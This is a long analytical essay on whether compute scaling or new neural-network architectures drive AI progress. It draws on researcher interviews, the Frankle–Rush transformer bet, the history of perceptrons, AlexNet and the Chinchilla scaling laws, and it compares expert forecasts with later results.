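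Testing an architecture properly is expensive, as scaling is, so tight budgets alone may not explain why academics work on architecture. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train various published models on academic hardware. Mamba, a state space model with 2.8 billion parameters, would need 133 days on four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, even with the fastest settings they found. They list research on new architectures among the work that academic laboratories complain they can no longer afford.

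A shortage of compute seems to push academics towards working on existing models. Most survey respondents (70–80%) used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and only 17% pretrained even models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) points out that many researchers can use the largest models only through a company's paid interface, without access to the models themselves. They can study a model's answers but can't replace its attention layers.

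Universities and companies differ less in computing power in published research than at the frontier. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, with no strong link between the number of GPUs and whether a paper came from a university or a company. However, few papers report their hardware, and companies dominated among the papers that used the most computing power. A company's published papers may also poorly represent its work on its main products.

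So academics' choice of topics is weak evidence of what they believe drives progress. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most of their respondents would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware, but they recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted the most frustrated researchers. "More expensive" could also mean either a larger model or a fair test of a new architecture. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that a US pilot programme for shared AI resources has supported about 900 research teams and educators. Comparing the teams' topics before and after they received compute would help show whether they had chosen those topics out of conviction or because they lacked compute.

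For now, the best evidence comes from Google, whose researchers worked on architecture even though they had plenty of compute. Its laboratories led the growth in training runs for much of the 2010s, and Cottier and colleagues credit it with 14 of the 26 innovations they consider, including the transformer.

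## What prominent researchers say and bet

Well-known researchers explain their views on scaling in essays, lectures and interviews, which include reasons that survey percentages leave out. Most of the famous sceptics want models to learn from different data or towards a different goal, and some would keep the transformer, although readers often take the debate to be between the transformer and a successor. The clearest prediction of a new architecture comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which became famous through scaling.

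### Scaling what already works

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still believed the Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basics: the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and numerically stable calculations. On this view, a network's architecture matters mainly if it gets in the way. The list includes more than size, since choosing data and objectives is a matter of method.

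Amodei's forecasts rest largely on trends. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as saying that if you "eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are increasing, you would expect to get there by 2026 or 2027. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) reports that he told a Morgan Stanley audience in March 2026, "We don't see a wall". Dubach takes this to refer to reinforcement learning and to compute used while answering, not to larger pretraining runs. If so, "scaling" had come to mean more than adding parameters and tokens.

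A smooth trend is also weak evidence about what causes progress. Developers changed their designs, data and training methods throughout, so the trend doesn't prove that compute alone was responsible. A steady supply of new methods might equally explain it.

Altman is optimistic about the current path too, but Dubach quotes him telling students that he would bet on an undiscovered architecture. He expects it to improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language researchers used before 2017. These views are compatible, because a better architecture could be useful without being necessary.

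Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that half of his laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. He has also said that "one or two big innovations" may be missing. In various interviews he has named continual learning, memory and long-term planning as weak points. Either a new architecture or a new way of training might fix any of these.

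Hassabis's even split describes effort at one company, and he didn't say how he measured it. The split could be quite different if measured in staff rather than chips. A sensible manager might also divide effort evenly without knowing which half will produce results. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more open about that uncertainty, saying "it's hard to know what we need."

### Sutskever's change of emphasis

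Ilya Sutskever has changed his position more than the others. He was OpenAI's chief scientist while it scaled up GPT. Patel titled one part of their March 2023 podcast conversation "New ideas are overrated", though Sutskever may not have put it that strongly. At a conference in December 2024, however, he predicted that pretraining "as we know it will end", because compute keeps growing while the supply of data, which comes from a single internet, does not.

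By his second interview, in November 2025, Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and Patel titled a section of the interview "We are squarely an age of research company". Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expected another age of research to follow. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. The diminishing returns in the scaling law make that plausible.

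Some readers concluded that he expected progress to stop. A few days later he wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people do. They need many more examples and fail in odd ways on unfamiliar tasks. He also discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going, so that a learner needn't wait until the end to find out. These are mostly points about learning. He declined to describe his own solution, and others have filled in the details. Trencseni (2025), for example, writes in *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* that Sutskever expects "different architectures, new learning paradigms, new training curricula". That is a reasonable guess at what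 an age of research would contain, but it makes architecture more prominent than Sutskever's own diagnosis does.

SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that Sutskever's company, SSI, had secured some of Nvidia's newest hardware. By late August the company had raised $7 billion and might have been close to showing a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Gilad's Hebrew article *Investment from Nvidia and a launch date* (2026) reported that the product was meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time. Searching for new methods also takes experiments that use a lot of compute, so these reports don't show that Sutskever has returned to his earlier emphasis on scale.

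### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that, by his account, he left because Meta had turned to catching up on language models, at the urging of people who believed that scaling them would produce AGI. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he explains that a world model predicts what will happen next, given the present state of the world and a possible action. A system with such a model can compare plans before acting.

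Part of his argument is a calculation he went through with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second. That makes 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000, or a little over 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to pretrain a large language model. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that much text.

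The two totals are about equal, so the calculation can't show that language models have too little data. LeCun argues that they have the wrong kind. The calculation doesn't quite show that either, because people who are blind from birth grow up intelligent without sight. But they still touch things, move around and learn what their actions lead to, which a model trained on text cannot do.

He also objects to what generative models learn to predict. If you balance a pen upright on your hand and let go, you know it will fall but not in which direction. A program trained to predict every pixel of the next video frame has to guess the direction anyway, along with many other details that nobody could know. LeCun told Gamble that he spent about ten years failing with this approach. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns the video into a more abstract description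 that leaves out what cannot be predicted, and makes its predictions about that description.

Despite its name, JEPA mainly changes the training objective. The V-JEPA video models that LeCun's team built at Meta use transformers. So LeCun could be entirely right about language models without anyone having to replace the transformer.

LeCun's more sweeping remarks are harder to defend. He told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that language models were "completely useless" for real signals such as video or data from industrial sensors, although many current models accept images and describe them well. He also told Gamble that language models cannot search for an answer and only produce one token after another. Models that write out long reasoning do try approaches and abandon them, but LeCun regards this as a very inefficient imitation of search. The disagreement therefore seems to be as much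 about efficiency as about what the models can do.

### Replies to "The Bitter Lesson"

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who later chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on hype, answered Sutton's essay within a week of its publication in March 2019. Sutton had favoured general methods over built-in human knowledge. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks replied that these methods still depend on human ingenuity, only in different places. Convolutional networks recognise a cat anywhere in a picture because their designers built that ability in. People also collect and label the data and design the chips. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the electricity, and warned that computing might not keep getting cheaper as quickly as Sutton assumed.

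His example is weaker now, because transformers later overtook convolutional networks at recognising images. The argument about total cost has held up better. Engineers still choose the attention pattern, the mixture of data and the learning schedule, as the long list of decisions behind Olmo 3 shows. But Sutton could accept all of that, because he was objecting to building in what people know about subjects like chess or grammar, and a learning schedule contains no such knowledge.

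Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the best-known case for a different design, a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic systems. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), he argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that falling prediction error doesn't amount to understanding.

This is a claim about design, but it doesn't require a new neural architecture. A developer can train an unmodified transformer to write a short program and pass it to an ordinary interpreter, which computes the answer exactly. In July 2025 Marcus argued that models that do this had vindicated him. A believer in scaling could describe the same models as large transformers that learned to use a tool. Neither description is wrong, so the success of these models doesn't show which side is right.

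Sutton himself criticizes language models. In September 2025 he told Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that they have no goal, and therefore no standard for judging one answer better than another. He also said they stop learning once people start using them, whereas animals learn all their lives. He granted that language models use enormous amounts of compute, but said they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

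People who cite the essay in support of ever larger language models draw a conclusion that its author doesn't. His objections concern goals and the source of the data. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers already meets some of them by giving the model a goal and a standard for judging its answers. But it doesn't let the model keep learning from its users, because the parameters normally stay fixed after release.

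The word "architecture" is ambiguous here too. In 2025 Sutton presented OaK (options and knowledge) as an architecture. It describes how an agent should form goals, learn skills and use them in planning, but does not specify what kind of neural network would do the learning.

### Positions in 2026

None of these researchers appears to have changed sides in 2026. LeCun, for example, warned in a January interview that the industry was heading for a dead end, according to a summary by NYU Courant (2026). He made the same case in April and July, and again in Seoul on 12 October, as the Chinese site Ifeng reported in *The next AI must understand the real world* (2026).

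One reason is that his view already allowed for the year's most impressive results. He accepts that language models work well in programming and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is essentially symbol manipulation, so even large advances there don't count against him. He points instead to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. A language model that could reliably run a robot in unfamiliar homes would be strong evidence against his view. He expects his alternative to take time too, and told the Brown audience that in five years we might, at best, be convinced that we are on a good path.

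### Whose opinions people hear

Journalists and organisers choose speakers partly for their fame and partly for the strength of their opinions. In one extreme case, the start-up Pathway, which develops a language model that is not a transformer, advertised a debate between "Transformer and post-Transformer corners", with "a clapometer that decides who takes the title". This format had no side for a researcher who thinks that data quality, training methods and architecture each matter somewhat.

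Nearly everyone quoted here has a company to fund. LeCun complained at Brown that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence, which gives his opponents a financial motive, but his own $1 billion in funding depends on those models falling short. Gamble discloses that the investment firm Zetta has invested in AMI Labs. Amodei sells the models that scaling produced, and Sutskever has to persuade investors that a company much smaller than OpenAI can still win.

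Remarks that don't help the speaker's case deserve more weight, such as LeCun's concession about mathematics and code. Altman's bet on an unknown architecture might be another, though promising further breakthroughs can help raise money. The quotations also make scepticism look rarer than it is. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes LeCun as having quit Meta to bet against the industry, but most of the researchers who answered AAAI's question shared his doubts about scaling, so he is much more isolated among companies than among researchers.

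### The transformer wager

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like model" would still be ahead on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gives the test as whether such a model holds the best results "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing".

Rush gave his reasons that October in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview for a Stanford course. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had come to the rather gloomy conclusion that nothing important about their core structure had changed, and that the advances had come from datasets, pretraining and extensions. He was also interested in S4, an early state space model that did well on several tasks, and he wanted to believe that someone in a university lab with a small budget could still invent something radically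 new.

Rush still expected to lose his bet with Frankle. Anyone training a very large model has to plan years ahead, he explained, and won't risk a major change of design. Chip makers then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes alternatives even harder to try. Rush called it a bet about "the sociology of science" as much as about language processing. A win for Frankle would therefore not prove that the transformer is the best possible design, because a better one may exist that nobody has paid to train at full size.

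With less than four weeks to go, Frankle is very likely to win. Forecasters also favored him. An undated price on Manifold, where people bet with play money, implied a 64% chance, while 19 forecasters answering much the same question on Metaculus (2024), a forecasting site, put it at 98%. Some of the gap may reflect doubt about how the two men would judge an unclear case. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

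People who make a wager have to define their terms and set a date, which interviews almost never require. But this wager involved only two people, and one of them took the side he thought would lose, so it is weaker evidence of what the field believes than even a small survey.

### Whether the leading models are still transformers

The best evidence on the wager's subject comes from *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), in which Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues reviewed the alternatives to standard attention. They also checked the leaderboards of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, on 2 October 2025. They knew of no model in any top 10 that used an alternative architecture. The only one in any top 30 was MiniMax-Text-01, on the web development leaderboard. It uses ordinary attention in one layer out of eight and an approximation that needs less computation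 in the rest. MiniMax went back to full attention for its next major model, M2, later that month.

Dubach cites this survey as finding that all the top models were transformers, which is slightly too strong because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their best models. The "T" in GPT stands for transformer, but the name alone is not proof of a model's architecture.

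Architecture varies more among smaller models. Fichtl and colleagues found several competitive alternatives to the transformer at around 1.5 billion parameters, where memory and speed matter most because the model may have to run on a phone. Between 14 and 70 billion parameters, they found no competitive model without some form of attention. Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, scored 67.4% on the MMLU exam, against 79.5% for Llama 3.1 and 86.1% for Qwen2.5, two somewhat larger transformers. Each developer used different training data, so these gaps can't be attributed to architecture alone.

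Mathematics gives one reason to expect attention to survive in some form. With full attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Alternatives avoid this, often by keeping a summary of fixed size, which can hold only so much detail. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Alman and Yu proved that a single-layer transformer can do certain tasks, such as finding the most similar documents in a large collection, that no method can do if its work grows appreciably more slowly than the square of the input's length. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, and it concerns the hardest cases, so a faster method could still do well on everyday text.

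Developers have responded by keeping full attention in some layers and reducing computation in the others. For a text of 128,000 tokens, a layer of full attention makes about 8.2 billion comparisons between tokens, while a layer restricted to the last 4,096 tokens makes about 0.5 billion. A network that restricts three layers in four this way, as Olmo 3 does, makes about 30% as many comparisons as one with full attention throughout.

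By 13 May 2026, when Fichtl and colleagues updated their survey, models that mix restricted and full attention had reached the top 5 for web development and the top 20 for text. These models included Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4. The survey classes them as hybrids, although every layer in them that relates tokens to each other uses some kind of attention. By the same standard, Olmo 3, which most people consider an ordinary transformer, is also a hybrid. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey from August 2026, goes further and describes a "current hybrid era" in which attention and state space models are converging. That describes where research is heading but doesn't establish that such combinations lead the benchmarks.

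### When a hybrid counts as a transformer

The two bettors largely have to decide what the wager's phrase "Transformer-like" covers. Rush told a Manifold user that a mixture-of-experts model counts as long as the experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which often contain transformer blocks, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

People who set up similar bets have written stricter rules, but these rules conflict. One Manifold market counts a model as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mainly through attention, including linear attention, a less compute-intensive variant. Another Manifold market counts transformers as still dominant even if the leading models are hybrids that merely contain transformer components. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* instead counts a significant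 fusion of a transformer with other components as a new architecture. The table applies the three rules to models with different mixtures of layers.

| Model | Layers that relate tokens to each other | Attention does most of the work | Hybrids still count as transformers | A significant fusion is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3 restricted attention to 1 full attention | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
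| Qwen3-Next | 3 Gated DeltaNet to 1 full attention | Unclear | Transformer | Probably new |
| Jamba | 7 state space to 1 full attention | Not a transformer | Transformer | Probably new |

How to classify Alibaba's Qwen3-Next under the first rule is unclear because experts disagree about its main operation, Gated DeltaNet. Dubach calls it linear attention, which would make the model a transformer. Fichtl and colleagues group it with recurrent models, though they describe the method it extends as a variant of the linear transformer. Both labels are defensible because the same calculation can be written as a kind of attention or as a running summary that each token updates.

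The ambiguity probably won't affect the outcome of this bet. The leading models whose designs were public in May 2026 resemble Olmo 3 more than Jamba, so Frankle would win under any of the three rules. Rush's best remaining chance is that the developer of a large closed model has replaced most of its attention layers without disclosing it, but he could win only if the developer made that public.

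## When the field's dominant view was wrong

Most of the field has sometimes been wrong, once for nearly two decades. After 1969 most AI researchers gave up on neural networks, and before 2012 most computer-vision researchers doubted that large ones could learn to recognise ordinary photographs. Supporters of scaling also made an expensive mistake in 2020, and survey respondents have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The researchers who doubted the transformer's rivals will have been right if Frankle wins his bet on it.

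### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine, which had a 20-by-20 grid of sensors, 512 "association units" and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. Each output unit multiplied the association units' signals by adjustable weights, added up the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. The Mark 1 is called a single-layer network because only the connections to the output units could learn. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights would solve a task, his training procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

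For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which a unit must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t cannot be below 0. Each input must pass the threshold alone, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. The problem can be solved by adding a unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and then sends the output unit a signal of −2, which cancels the two inputs.

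In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT extended this kind of argument to images. They assumed that each association unit should take input from only a small part of the grid, since the design was meant to combine many simple local observations. One of their tasks was to tell whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece. Imagine a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. For the perceptron to get the first two cases right, each change alone must push the total past the threshold. No association unit takes input from both ends, so the effects of the two changes add. Together they push the total even further past the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

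They also showed that telling whether the number of active sensors is odd or even requires at least one association unit that sees the whole grid. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

Minsky and Papert's view of networks with several trainable layers was an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", not a proven result. They called testing that judgement an important research problem.

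### What the field concluded

Most of the field read the book as a judgement on neural networks in general. Papert admitted in 1988 that AI researchers had treated it as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific rival theories as evidence for their own approach. ARPA, the US defence research agency, which provided about three-quarters of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974, had also decided in favour of symbolic AI.

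The consensus was weaker outside the United States. Olazaran points out that a 1973 review of AI for the British government's research council gave as much attention to work resembling neural networks as to symbolic AI. Minsky's remark that ten years passed without another significant paper on perceptrons also seems somewhat exaggerated, perhaps out of pride, because Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg and others kept doing important work on neural networks in the 1970s.

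The book also came late. Rosenblatt himself had listed fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, including how to train several layers, and a 1961 review had already used "exclusive or" to explain the limits of one layer. By the time the book appeared, hardly anyone was left to answer it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training multilayer networks, and around 1965 he moved to antennas and signal filters, where his single-layer learning rule worked very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped in 1966 when its funding ran out. Rosenblatt continued on small grants until his death in 1971.

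His colleague David Block did try, arguing that perceptron researchers had always regarded a single layer as a first step. He added that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. But he could only promise that larger networks would do better once someone had the mathematics to analyse them.

Olazaran is right that the limits of single-layer networks did not logically justify rejecting all networks. Using a sociological method, he also treats the winning side's superiority as a result of how the dispute ended, never as a cause. That is harder to accept here because in 1969 the symbolic programs worked on some problems, while several capable groups had failed to train a deeper network. A researcher could sensibly have worked on something other than networks. The mistake was to conclude that no training method existed because none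 had been found.

A version of the missing method, backpropagation, already existed. It starts from the error at a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each connection contributed. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, says it was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and the 1980s. Few people noticed it until the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart and colleagues used it to train multilayer networks. By one count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural-network researchers rose from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. The consensus had lasted about 17 years from the book's publication, or 20 from when most groups gave up.

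This reversal doesn't clearly favour either architecture or scale. Adding layers is an architectural change, but researchers had known since at least 1961 that it would help. They lacked a way to train the extra layers.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the official account of the dispute was a product of symbolic AI's rise, and that people rewrote it after neural networks revived. Accounts of what the field once believed can therefore reflect which approach was dominant when they were written.

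### Deep networks before 2012

Something like a belief in scaling appeared during that revival. When DARPA, formerly ARPA, announced a neural network programme in 1988, its deputy director of research described it as a gamble on the idea that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance". He admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support this. A DARPA study had led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

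For a long time, networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers decided that learning one from random starting weights was too difficult. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most vision researchers thought people had to design a vision system carefully by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design such a system.

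This account comes from the side that won the argument, and there seems to be no poll of vision researchers from the time. The systems the sceptics built are better evidence of the field's view. In ImageNet's annual contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Both the second-best entry of 2012 and the best results published before it used classifiers trained on features that people had designed.

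The 2012 ImageNet competition went badly against researchers who were sceptical of deep networks. AlexNet, entered by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, failed to include the right category among its five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. LeCun had combined convolutional networks with backpropagation 23 years earlier, in 1989, but most vision researchers switched to deep networks only in the year or two after AlexNet.

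Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of their choices separately, which gives some idea of where the improvement came from.

| Choice | Type of change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler rule for each unit's output | Architecture | Training about six times faster, on a small set of images |
| Adjusting each unit's signal to those of its neighbours | Architecture | Error 1.2 points lower |
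| Letting summarised regions of the image overlap | Architecture | Error 0.3 points lower |
| Twice as many filters per convolutional layer, using two GPUs | Scale | Error 1.2 points lower |
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | More compute | Error 1.8 points lower |
| Adding two networks pretrained on 15 million images | More data and compute | Error 1.1 points lower |

The two architectural changes with a measured effect on error account for about 1.5 of the 10.9 points between AlexNet and the runner-up. The faster output rule may have mattered much more, because Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. The measured effects can't simply be added together, since each test started from a different version of the system.

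They give much of the credit to the dataset, which they call "the essential missing ingredient". Earlier collections of labelled images usually had tens of thousands of pictures, and the contest provided 1.2 million. Data alone can't explain the win, because the other contestants had the same images, and a single AlexNet trained only on them still had an error rate of 18.2%, 8 points lower than the runner-up's. The network improved more than its rivals did from having so many examples, but learning from them took a lot of computation, which two graphics chips completed in five or six days.

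AlexNet was mainly an old architecture at a new scale, with a few useful changes. Architecture became more important again soon afterwards. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three, which Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances. One of the papers they cite for this introduced residual networks.

### The hardware lottery

The long wait before 2012 had a lot to do with chips. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

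Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of these multiplications can happen at once because they don't depend on each other. An ordinary processor of the 1980s executed instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel, which made networks with many layers impractically slow. Engineers designed most of the specialized AI machines of the time for logic programming, which was then the mainstream approach. The popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic.

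The chips that finally helped were GPUs, which were developed for video games. A GPU draws images by doing many simple calculations in parallel, and in the 2000s a few researchers realised that it could train neural networks in the same way. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with one published a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

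This also helps explain the perceptron dispute. Minsky and Papert showed that a short conventional program could check whether a figure is connected, but that program suited the computers of 1969 and the network they compared it with did not. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt for the US Navy, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless then because the means to build it "were not there". The field may have been right to expect little from networks in the near term, although it was too pessimistic about what they could eventually do.

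Hooker's idea can explain too much, because a supporter of any failed method can blame the chips. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The outcome is also not entirely a matter of luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design, for instance by writing algorithms for a new kind of chip before it is widely available.

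Hardware still favors some methods over others, though. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image architecture meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. By her 2020 figures, a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Makers need a use that will last more than three years, so they design for methods that are already popular. Rush raised the same problem about transformers, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites text generation by diffusion as an alternative that researchers might neglect.

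Evidence that transformers scale well partly reflects how efficiently the chips run them. Counting arithmetic operations misses this effect, because an architecture that needs fewer operations can still take longer to train if the chip runs them inefficiently.

### The 2020 scaling laws

Supporters of scaling have also shared a view about how to use extra compute that turned out to be wrong. The influential scaling laws of 2020 implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this approach. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind listed five of the largest language models of the period, which had 137 to 530 billion parameters, and none had been trained on more than 300 billion tokens.

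In March 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on the MMLU exam.

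The table uses the scaling formula, with the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, to show why. Its last row splits GPT-3's compute between model size and training data in Chinchilla's proportions. The losses are estimates from the formula, not measurements of these models, which had different training data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
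|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.059 | 0.131 | 2.007 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.131 | 1.998 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.973 |
| GPT-3's compute, rebalanced | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 20 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.090 | 0.084 | 1.991 |

GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on too little data for their size, which caused most of their avoidable loss. Going from GPT-3's size to Gopher's took 60% more compute and lowered the loss by only 0.009. A model with a better balance of size and data could beat Gopher with less than two-thirds of its compute.

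By the same formula, a balanced model could match GPT-3's loss with about 61% of its training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.6. That is similar to the gain the Allen Institute for AI got from redesigning Olmo 3, but it requires no change of architecture. The balanced model would also need less than a third as much computation per token as GPT-3.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error largely to the learning-rate schedule. The earlier experiments had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, which made short runs look worse than they should have and hid how well a smaller model can do with more data. Many companies had relied on the same published result, so their agreement added little evidence that it was right.

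The correction took just over two years, much less than the earlier reversals. Both sides already accepted the same measure of success, and DeepMind had the resources to run a decisive test. The new ratio also had a limitation. It minimises loss for a given amount of *training* compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, which would be wasteful by Chinchilla's standard but makes sense for a small model that many people will run.

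People who believed in scaling were therefore right that more compute would help, but misjudged how to allocate it. Their mistake would not have shown up in a survey that covered only whether scale drives progress.

### Forecasts compared with events

Surveys record forecasts that can later be checked against what happened. In October 2023, respondents to an AI Impacts survey predicted that AI would solve a mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2050. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

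*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

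The question may explain a little of the gap. The 27-year figure was a median estimate of when the chance would reach 50%, so respondents must have thought an earlier date possible, and the format of such a question can change the answer by many years. A strict judge might also want a proof that AI found alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But solutions to two such problems arrived within three months of each other, which would be a remarkable coincidence if 2050 had been a good central estimate.

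The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

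That score is imprecise. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, so a standard margin of error for its underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. But even the lower end is slightly above the forecast for 2026, and the institute had already found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI's "time horizon" on software tasks, a measure from the evaluation group METR. The horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model at the time had a horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Most of the rise expected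 for 2026 had already happened, though the forecast was not yet wrong.

Such examples are easy to cherry-pick. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, is a useful check because Epoch AI reported the outcome of every benchmark question in it. The 421 respondents made their forecasts for the end of 2025 around the start of that year.

| Benchmark | Subject | Median forecast | Outcome |
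|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
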